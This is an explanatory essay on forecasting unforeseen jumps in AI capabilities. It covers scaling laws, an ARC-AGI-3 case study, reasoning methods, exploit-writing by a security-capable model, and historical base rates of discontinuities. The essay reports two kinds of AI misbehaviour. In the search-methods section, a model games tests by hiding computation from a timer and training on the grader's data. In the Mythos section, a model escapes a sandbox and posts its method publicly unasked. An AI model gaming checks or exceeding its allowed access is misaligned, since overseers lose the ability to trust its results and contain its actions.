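# Anticipating unforeseen jumps in AI capabilities: forecasting, horizon scanning and expert elicitation

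## What a capability jump is and the terms needed to discuss it

A capability jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden gain in AI performance that puts some measure well above the level expected for that date from its past trend. A capability is anything an AI system can do when people prompt it, equip it and run it well, whether or not anyone has tried it yet. Many jumps involve unplanned capabilities, which the developers neither aimed for nor predicted. Some are welcome, such as a sudden gain in mathematics, while others are dangerous, such as a sudden gain in breaking into computer networks. Developers, governments and forecasters try to spot jumps early because safeguards and laws take months or years to prepare, and most plans assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its recent pace.

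### How a language model gets its abilities

Most leading AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The network learns grammar, coding and factual recall all from this one task. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) recall in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that this surprised many researchers.

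Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict this loss, L, from the size of the training run. A common form is L = E + a/C^b, where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that no model gets below, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11% of the loss above E. Because the curve is smooth, developers trust it enough to plan expensive runs around it.

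A model's abilities can jump even when its loss falls smoothly. On a test of three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers call an ability emergent when performance is near chance in smaller models, or early in training, and well above chance in larger models, or later in training. Some of the suddenness disappears when the scoring gives partial credit. To see when an ability appears during training, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves along the way.

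Capability gains now come from reinforcement learning and inference compute as well as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Using more of it, for example to let the model reason longer before it answers, can raise a score without retraining.

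The scores mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A program called a harness connects the model to the benchmark. It delivers each task, stores the history and passes along any tools, and it can affect the scores as much as the model does.

### Four events that people call a jump

Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark has risen by 5 points a year and is now 35%. If the trend continued, the best score next year would be 40%. A score of 70% would be a jump, even if progress then returned to 5 points a year. Detecting a jump requires dated scores on an unchanged test over a period long enough to establish a trend.

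Suppose instead that the score rises by 8 points a year from now on. No single result looks startling, since 43% instead of 40% could be noise, but after five years the score is 15 points above the old trend. This lasting increase in the rate of progress is an acceleration, or trend break. Analysts find accelerations, usually after they have begun, by fitting trends to many models at once. They often use broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete.

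A surprise is an outcome to which forecasters gave a low probability. It depends on their expectations rather than on the size of the change, so they can be surprised by a result that follows the trend or correctly predict a jump. McKenzie (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to computer science, by listing discontinuity among the objective characteristics of emergent phenomena and unpredictability among the subjective ones. Surprises can be identified reliably only if forecasters recorded their probabilities beforehand, because people tend to remember having expected an event once it has happened.

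Finally, a capability may have been present but unnoticed. Someone changes the prompt, tools or settings, and the score jumps even though the model's weights haven't changed. No trend line on the old test would have predicted this. Finding such capabilities requires more thorough testing of existing models to close the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do.

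One event can be several of these at once. ARC Prize's December 2024 post *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that scores on the first of the foundation's ARC-AGI reasoning tests had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%. That gain equals more than 50 years of progress at the earlier pace, which is how historians of technology tend to measure a jump. The foundation also called it surprising. The result is somewhat less dramatic because OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice tasks, but few results in AI look more like a sharp break from the earlier trend. Leading models now score 98.5% on that test.

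### A worked case: ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched the third test in the series in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players are not told the rules or the goal, so they have to work them out by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model uses on each level with a baseline from human players, and 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. One set of games is public, and ARC Prize uses a second, semi-private set for official scores.

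The table gives official scores on the standard setup, which uses the same plain harness for every company's model. The launch score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the June score from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the July scores from the dated list in ARC Prize's *Results*. The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November score from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The odds are the score divided by the difference between 100% and the score.

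| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Odds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | 0.005 | |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 | × 3.0 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.084 | × 5.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 | × 5.1 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 | × 3.9 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 3.8 | × 2.2 |

A score with a floor and a ceiling tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and steep in the middle. Steady multiplication of the odds produces this shape. In percentage points, the score barely moves and then jumps, but the one-point gain by June and the 32-point gain by September multiply the odds by similar factors. This favours steady progress on a steep part of the curve as the explanation.

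The dates support it less. The odds took 68 days to triple at first, then grew fivefold in the 15 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A line through the March and June scores reaches about 3% on 24 July and 6% on 2 September. Against that baseline, the actual scores of 30.2% and 62.7% are enormous jumps. A line through the June and early July scores reaches 14% and 50% on the same dates, so the July score still stands out but the September score hardly does. Each line is based on only two points, so neither is very reliable. The test was too new to have a trend, which is a general problem because the largest gains show up on new benchmarks.

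The apparent size and timing of the jump also depend on which models ARC Prize had tested. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's "Fable-class" models had reached around 20% before Opus 5 set its record. If that figure is for the same games, Opus 5 raised the best score from around 20% to 30%, and the steepest rise probably came in June, when ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5 without an ARC-AGI-3 score.

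Scores also depend on the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. With the reasoning retained and long histories summarised instead of cut, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In July, a harness by Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. It reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

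Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% a few weeks earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new harness, because the games were public, Fable 5 replayed those on which Opus 4.8 did badly, and the better of the two scores counted. Part of the improvement also came from the harness, which prescribes a scientific method. Even so, much of the ability to play these games already existed in early summer, and the official scores showed little of it.

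The setup does not explain the whole rise, because the models also improved a great deal in eight weeks. ARC Prize now reports a second, adapted setup that retains reasoning and summarises long histories, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard setup, and from 38.3% to 99.9% with reasoning retained. The second comparison mixes the public and semi-private games, but Sol did worse on the semi-private ones, so if anything the mix understates the gain.

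ARC Prize describes a pattern that may help to explain the steep rise in scores. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, either fail to work out a game's mechanics or work them out and then play about as efficiently as people do. Small improvements in working out the mechanics could therefore raise scores a lot. Less capable models still scored near zero in the autumn. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 2.55% on this test, compared with 81.7% on the previous ARC test.

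The case combines a fast, real rise on a steep part of the curve with a change of setup and a capability that had gone unnoticed. Whether it includes a jump in the strict sense depends on a baseline that nobody had time to establish. The common summary, from under 1% in March to 100% in November, overstates the change because it compares scores from different setups. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup. On the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), below Fable 5.2's 79%.

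It was also a surprise, at least to the people who built the test. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The size of the surprise is hard to judge because ARC Prize gave no probability with its published hypothesis.

### Forecasting, expert elicitation and horizon scanning

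Forecasting means giving probabilities for the answers to stated questions. The question "Will any model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by 5 September 2026?" is ambiguous because the answer is yes on the adapted setup and no on the standard one. Much of the work in forecasting is removing such ambiguities before anyone answers.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting those probabilities from people and combining them, for instance by asking twenty researchers separately, showing them each other's reasons, and averaging their second answers. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that no existing forecast covers. In June 2026 a panel could have given careful odds on the next ARC-AGI-3 record without anyone asking whether the harness was discarding the model's reasoning, which turned out to be the question that mattered. Horizon scanning is meant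 to find such questions so that forecasters can then estimate probabilities for them.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions, about seventy of the events should occur. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the questions:

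- Forecast 80%, and it happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast 30%, and it does not: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The score is the average, 0.065. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

Both measures can mislead when events are rare, because a forecaster can score well without ever warning that a jump is coming. Suppose jumps occur in one year out of ten. Someone who forecasts a 10% chance every year is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09. Someone who forecasts 0% every year gets 0.10, which is only slightly worse.

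### What a useful warning needs

A warning has to come early enough to act on. Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the capability. OpenAI published its finding about the two settings on 29 July, and the 99.9% score followed five weeks later. Five weeks is plenty of time to rerun older models with better settings, but far too short to pass a law.

An alarm also has to be right often enough that people keep paying attention to it. Suppose a jump comes in one quarter out of twenty, and an alarm goes off before 80% of jumps but also in 10% of ordinary quarters. Over 200 quarters, there would be 10 jumps, 8 correct alarms and 19 false ones. About 70% of the alarms would be false, even though the 80% and 10% rates make the alarm sound accurate. A stricter trigger would reduce false alarms but miss more jumps, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake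 does.

Somebody also has to act on it. The surest way to arrange this is to set a warning threshold, which is a measured level, below the level of concern, at which a named person or body has agreed in advance to take a specific action. Nobody had made such an agreement for the July finding, but it did reach people who could use it. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair. Since September, ARC Prize has published scores on both setups.

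## How new research methods give AI systems abilities nobody planned

In the ARC-AGI-3 case, models could play the games weeks before the official scores showed it. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and people tend to call such abilities unplanned. The word can mean that the developers didn't aim for the ability, that they didn't predict it, or that people noticed it only once the model existed. An ability can be unplanned in one of these senses but not the others.

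Whether a capability was unplanned in the strict sense depends only on whether developers aimed for it and whether anyone predicted it. Late notice is a separate matter, but it may be the most important one for dangerous abilities, because nobody prepares safeguards against something they have not noticed. Aims are fairly easy to establish because companies usually describe what they trained a model to do, but predictions are harder because few companies publish any before a training run. Krakauer and colleagues list analogical reasoning and legal reasoning among the abilities that researchers have called emergent only because nobody explicitly trained for them. Calling them emergent on that basis does not show whether anyone predicted them or whether they were noticed late.

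### Training on one goal yields another skill

Language models learn to translate and add numbers because those skills help them predict text. When a web page lists English phrases beside their French equivalents, a model predicts the next French phrase best if it works out from the earlier lines that this is a list of translations, and then translates. Training strengthens the model's ability both to spot the pattern and to continue it. A user can later put a few examples of some other task in the prompt, and the model will often continue that pattern too, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this few-shot learning.

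OpenAI's GPT-2 gave an early example of an ability nobody had planned. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that GPT-2 could translate French into English after seeing example pairs. It did so badly, scoring 11.5 on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, while the best system that had learned without paired texts scored 33.5. The result still surprised the researchers, because they had removed non-English pages from the training text and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

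GPT-3, a year later, is better known but less surprising. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, built a model with 175 billion parameters partly to test their expectation that few-shot learning would improve with size. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit addition problems right with a few dozen examples in the prompt, 66% with one example and 34% with none. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so the model was mostly not repeating memorized answers. Nobody had aimed the training at arithmetic, and although the researchers were looking for few-shot learning, its strength and the number of tasks it covered were unexpected.

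Krakauer and colleagues also mention an argument that many supposedly emergent abilities come from few-shot learning, which grows predictably with model size, combined with later training to follow instructions. If that is right, a forecaster could track few-shot learning instead of hundreds of separate tasks.

### A new way of using an existing model

Sometimes the new method is only a different prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model school mathematics problems. It solved 18% when the examples in the prompt gave only the answers, and 57% when eight examples also showed the working. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no examples and only added the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised the score of a model in the GPT-3 family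 from 18% to 79% on one set of arithmetic problems.

Writing out intermediate steps helps because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If it has to answer 23 × 17 immediately, all the work must fit into that amount. If it first writes 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, each extra token gives it another round of calculation, and the written text serves as its memory. Adding 230 and 161 to get 391 is then easy.

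Google had not trained PaLM to respond to prompts that led it to show its working. Researchers had previously trained models to show their working, but they had not shown that prompting alone would be enough. PaLM's weights were the same with and without these prompts, so the model already had the ability before anyone prompted it this way.

This kind of jump is hard to warn about because it needs no training run that outsiders could watch. It can also affect every sufficiently capable model at once, including models that people have already downloaded.

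### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers next trained models to do what the prompts had got them to do. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On AIME, a competition for strong American school students, it solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had planned for better reasoning, but not for the faster progress that followed.

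DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a simpler recipe in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, its researchers described a model called R1-Zero, which they trained from a base model without first showing it any examples of good reasoning. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer and sample a group of attempts, say 16.
2. Have a program mark each final answer right or wrong, and check that the output follows the required format.
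3. Subtract the group's average mark from each attempt's mark, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody marks the reasoning, so the model can drift towards whatever kind of reasoning tends to produce right answers.

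R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and to start again with another approach. Its reasoning also mixed languages, which made it hard to read. DeepSeek's researchers discouraged this in the next version, but doing so slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek's researchers intended R1-Zero to score higher, but they had not specified that it should check its own answers or mix languages. The checking was foreseeable, because OpenAI had described similar behaviour in o1 four months earlier. It may also not have been new to the model, since Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek's base model already reflected on its answers before any reinforcement learning. They also attributed some of the growth in answer length to the training formula, which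 penalised each token of a wrong answer less when the answer was long.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models given many attempts at each problem solved as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions, or more. On this view, the training turns an ability that shows up once in 200 attempts into one that shows up nearly every time, which would still look like a jump on any normal test. This probably doesn't fully explain later models, because it is hard to believe that a base model from 2024 would have produced the mathematics that models produced in late 2026 in any feasible number of attempts.

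### Fewer errors per step make much longer tasks possible

An AI agent that carries out a long task has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose it makes an error at each step with probability e, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes with even odds:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69/e

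| Error per step | Steps completed with even odds | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 34 | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |

Halving a system's error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. An improvement from 98% to 99.5% on a test of single steps would look like a small gain near the maximum score, but it raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 13% to 61%.

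Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, which has the same effect as making fewer. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of its errors in time can complete tasks as long as an agent with an error rate of 0.1% can. However, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that models made more mistakes when the text in front of them contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reasoned before each step largely avoided this. The formula is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve, but it can't predict an exact date.

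Developers aim for reliability, and a forecaster who knew the error rate could use it to predict performance on longer tasks. But developers are less likely to have listed every long task, such as breaking into a computer network, that will become feasible when the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Researchers normally test new methods on small models because large ones are expensive. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a problem with this practice. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed that period's innovations from small models one at a time and could account for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the estimated gain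 unexplained.

They then compared the transformer, which underlies today's language models, with the LSTM, the network design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with computation. By extrapolating to the largest training runs, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the change of design.

The scaling law L = E + a/C^b shows how this can happen. Suppose two designs have the same E and a, but b is 0.05 for the old design and 0.06 for the new one. Let one unit of computation be the amount at which they perform equally. A cautious researcher might test the new design at that scale and find no advantage. But the old design needs C^1.2 units to match what the new one does with C, so the new design is 10 times more efficient at 100,000 units and 100 times more efficient at 10 billion.

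The inventors of the transformer were trying to build a better network, so only the size of the benefit was unexpected. The figure of 6,930 depends on a long extrapolation and on the choice of the LSTM as the starting point. The practical lesson, that an unimpressive result on a small model does not rule out a large gain later, depends only on the advantage growing with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that if much progress depends on algorithms of this kind, it could slow down considerably once developers can no longer increase the scale of training.

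### Searching for solutions that nobody specified

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) looks for better computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program runs each new version, and the system keeps the promising ones to change further. After many rounds, the best program may contain ideas that no person suggested.

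DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to find improvements, so that ability was planned, but the researchers could not have said beforehand what the improvements would be. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. On a collection of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

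The same freedom lets a system find ways to score well that its developers did not want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives two examples from tests of AI research skills. In one, the model had to speed up a training program, and it moved the calculation to a part of the code that was not timed. In the other, it had to forecast a series of numbers, and it found the grader's test data and trained on them. The evaluators had not seen either trick before in these tests. They caught both by checking the transcripts, and excluded the affected runs.

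### Claude Mythos Preview and software vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway to control in another 29 attempts.

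Another test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives much the same explanation. The word "explicitly" still allows for training in related skills. Anthropic wanted the model to program better, and a programmer who can repair a security flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to see how much of it concerned security.

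It is less clear whether Anthropic predicted the ability. Early signs in training suggested very strong general capabilities, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use a new model widely. Anthropic in effect forecast general strength, but it has published no forecast of the model's skill at writing exploits. In March it wrote, correctly, that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but employees had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February. Outsiders who relied on that statement to predict near-future abilities would have been badly wrong within weeks.

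Anthropic noticed the ability in testing, after it had a working model but before any public release. It noticed some related behaviour later than it would have liked. A tester told an early version, which some staff were already using, to escape from a closed-off computer and send a message. The model did so by gaining broad internet access, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk such early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. Its automated tests did not reproduce long working sessions on networked computers well enough to reveal the problem.

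How far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend depends on the skill. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and places the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws is much less certain, because earlier models were already good at it. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a sharp rise in disclosures of flaws after April, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for people to look for them. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise found a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

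The gain may have been larger in exploits because an exploit can require several steps to succeed in a row. One of the browser exploits that Mythos Preview wrote chained together four flaws. A model that succeeds at each link of such a chain 30% of the time completes all four in 0.8% of attempts, while one that succeeds 80% of the time completes them in 41%. Results from ExploitBench, a test that splits the work on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into stages, are consistent with this explanation. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the engine's protective barrier. It ran its own code on 21 of the 41, which no other model did even once in the same setup.

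Mythos Preview's hacking skills only partly fit the definition of an unplanned capability. Anthropic was already testing its models for such skills, so it clearly thought the models might develop them, but it seems to have been surprised by how strong the skills were.

Defenders and attackers can use the same skill. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would have let anyone crash a machine remotely. The thousand-run search cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. The company therefore gave access first to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before similar models became common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successor describes one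 model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals in three tiers of access.

### How people can verify a result before they understand it

Running an exploit shows whether it works, and many mathematical results are similarly easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are correct without showing how anyone found them.

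A formal proof extends this to whole theorems. The prover writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because the kernel checks one step at a time, it can verify a proof of any length without the overview that a mathematician would call understanding.

The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask of such a proof:

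- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem it states?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

People have to answer the first question by reading, but only the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. Computers can do the rest. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had answers by the next day. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked nearly 1.5 million declarations, in case the first kernel had a bug, and found no errors.

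Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. Two days after the announcement, the guide had 265 pages but still assumed thirteen hypotheses without proving them, because that part of the argument existed only in Lean. A shorter version of the proof appeared on 25 November and also passed the checks. It has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, which should make it easier to understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

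A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day the Lean proof passed its checks, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared with another proposed proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand in the ordinary way. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

The Riemann proof came from deliberate work. Developers had long trained models on mathematics, and Alpöge guided Claude towards this problem for months. The surprising part was the timing, and forecasters had done poorly on mathematics in general.

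The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on, had been refuted a month earlier. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one must set n true-or-false variables to satisfy every three-part condition in a list. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to n for any method. A method that took 2^(n/log n) steps, for example, would refute it but still be far too slow for large puzzles, which is why the question of whether P equals NP is still open.

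OpenAI released its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean. Anthropic published another refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. Both companies wanted models that could do research mathematics, but nobody could have planned on a discovery that contradicted the standard assumption. Researchers understood this result quickly, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they had posted simpler proofs within days.

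### Learning chess concepts from AlphaZero

People can sometimes identify the ideas used by a system whose results they already trust. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat the strongest chess program of the time. Its developers aimed for a strong player but did not choose which ideas it would use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the system for ideas that human players did not have.

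The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero considered two lines of play and judged one clearly better. They used the network's internal activity along both lines to calculate a direction, a pattern of numbers that was consistently stronger along the better line. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it passed two tests. First, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn the concept from example positions and then choose the right moves in new ones. Second, the concept had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in games between top human players, which they took as a sign that it was new.

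Four top grandmasters then tried, without help, to solve chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on the same concepts, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried puzzles they had not seen. All four did better on these than on the first set.

The evidence is thin because the study tested only four grandmasters. If each had an even chance of improving for unrelated reasons, all four would improve about one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group practising on other puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the format. Still, grandmasters at this level have studied chess since childhood, and a short session of ordinary practice probably wouldn't help them much. The first version of the study appeared in 2023, about six years after AlphaZero's victories showed that its ideas worked.

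## Estimating how often jumps happen from the history of technology

The share of alarms that turn out false depends heavily on how often jumps happen, so a forecaster should estimate that frequency before looking at current signs of a jump. The usual method is to start with a base rate, which is how often an event happened in similar past cases, and revise this starting probability, called a prior, as evidence comes in. AI's history is too short to provide a base rate, since most of its benchmarks are only a few years old, so researchers have counted jumps in older technologies such as ships, bridges and explosives.

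### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made the largest count between 2015 and 2020. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers measured each jump. They took a series of records, such as the longest bridge in the world at each date, and fitted a trend to the earlier points. Then they calculated how many years early the new record had arrived:

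size of jump in years = (new value − value the trend predicted for that date) / past yearly rate

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. On that trend, it would be 610 today. If the new record is 800, it exceeds the trend by 190, and dividing by 2 a year gives a jump of 95 years.

For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same formula works with logarithms. If a measure that has been growing 10% a year suddenly triples, it has made ln 3 / ln 1.1, or about 11.5, years of progress at once. If a year has passed since the last record, the trend accounts for one of those years and the jump is the remaining 10.5. But if the researcher treats the earlier growth as a straight line, rising by 10 a year to 100, the leap from 100 to 300 counts as 20 years of progress. The two trends look almost the same over a short stretch, but the choice between them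 can change the answer a lot.

AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and jumps of more than 100 years "large". It counted a jump as "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised results for 37 trends. Ten events produced large, robust jumps and five produced moderate, robust ones. Another 48 put some measure at least ten years ahead of its best-guess trend, but those trends were too unclear for the leads to be remarkable. The sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020.

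| Date | Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Size of largest ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Greatest altitude of an object | 227 |
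| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A copper-based ceramic | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this kind, and the average trend had one per thousand years. Grace had expected fewer jumps. Though rare, they were large enough to account for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

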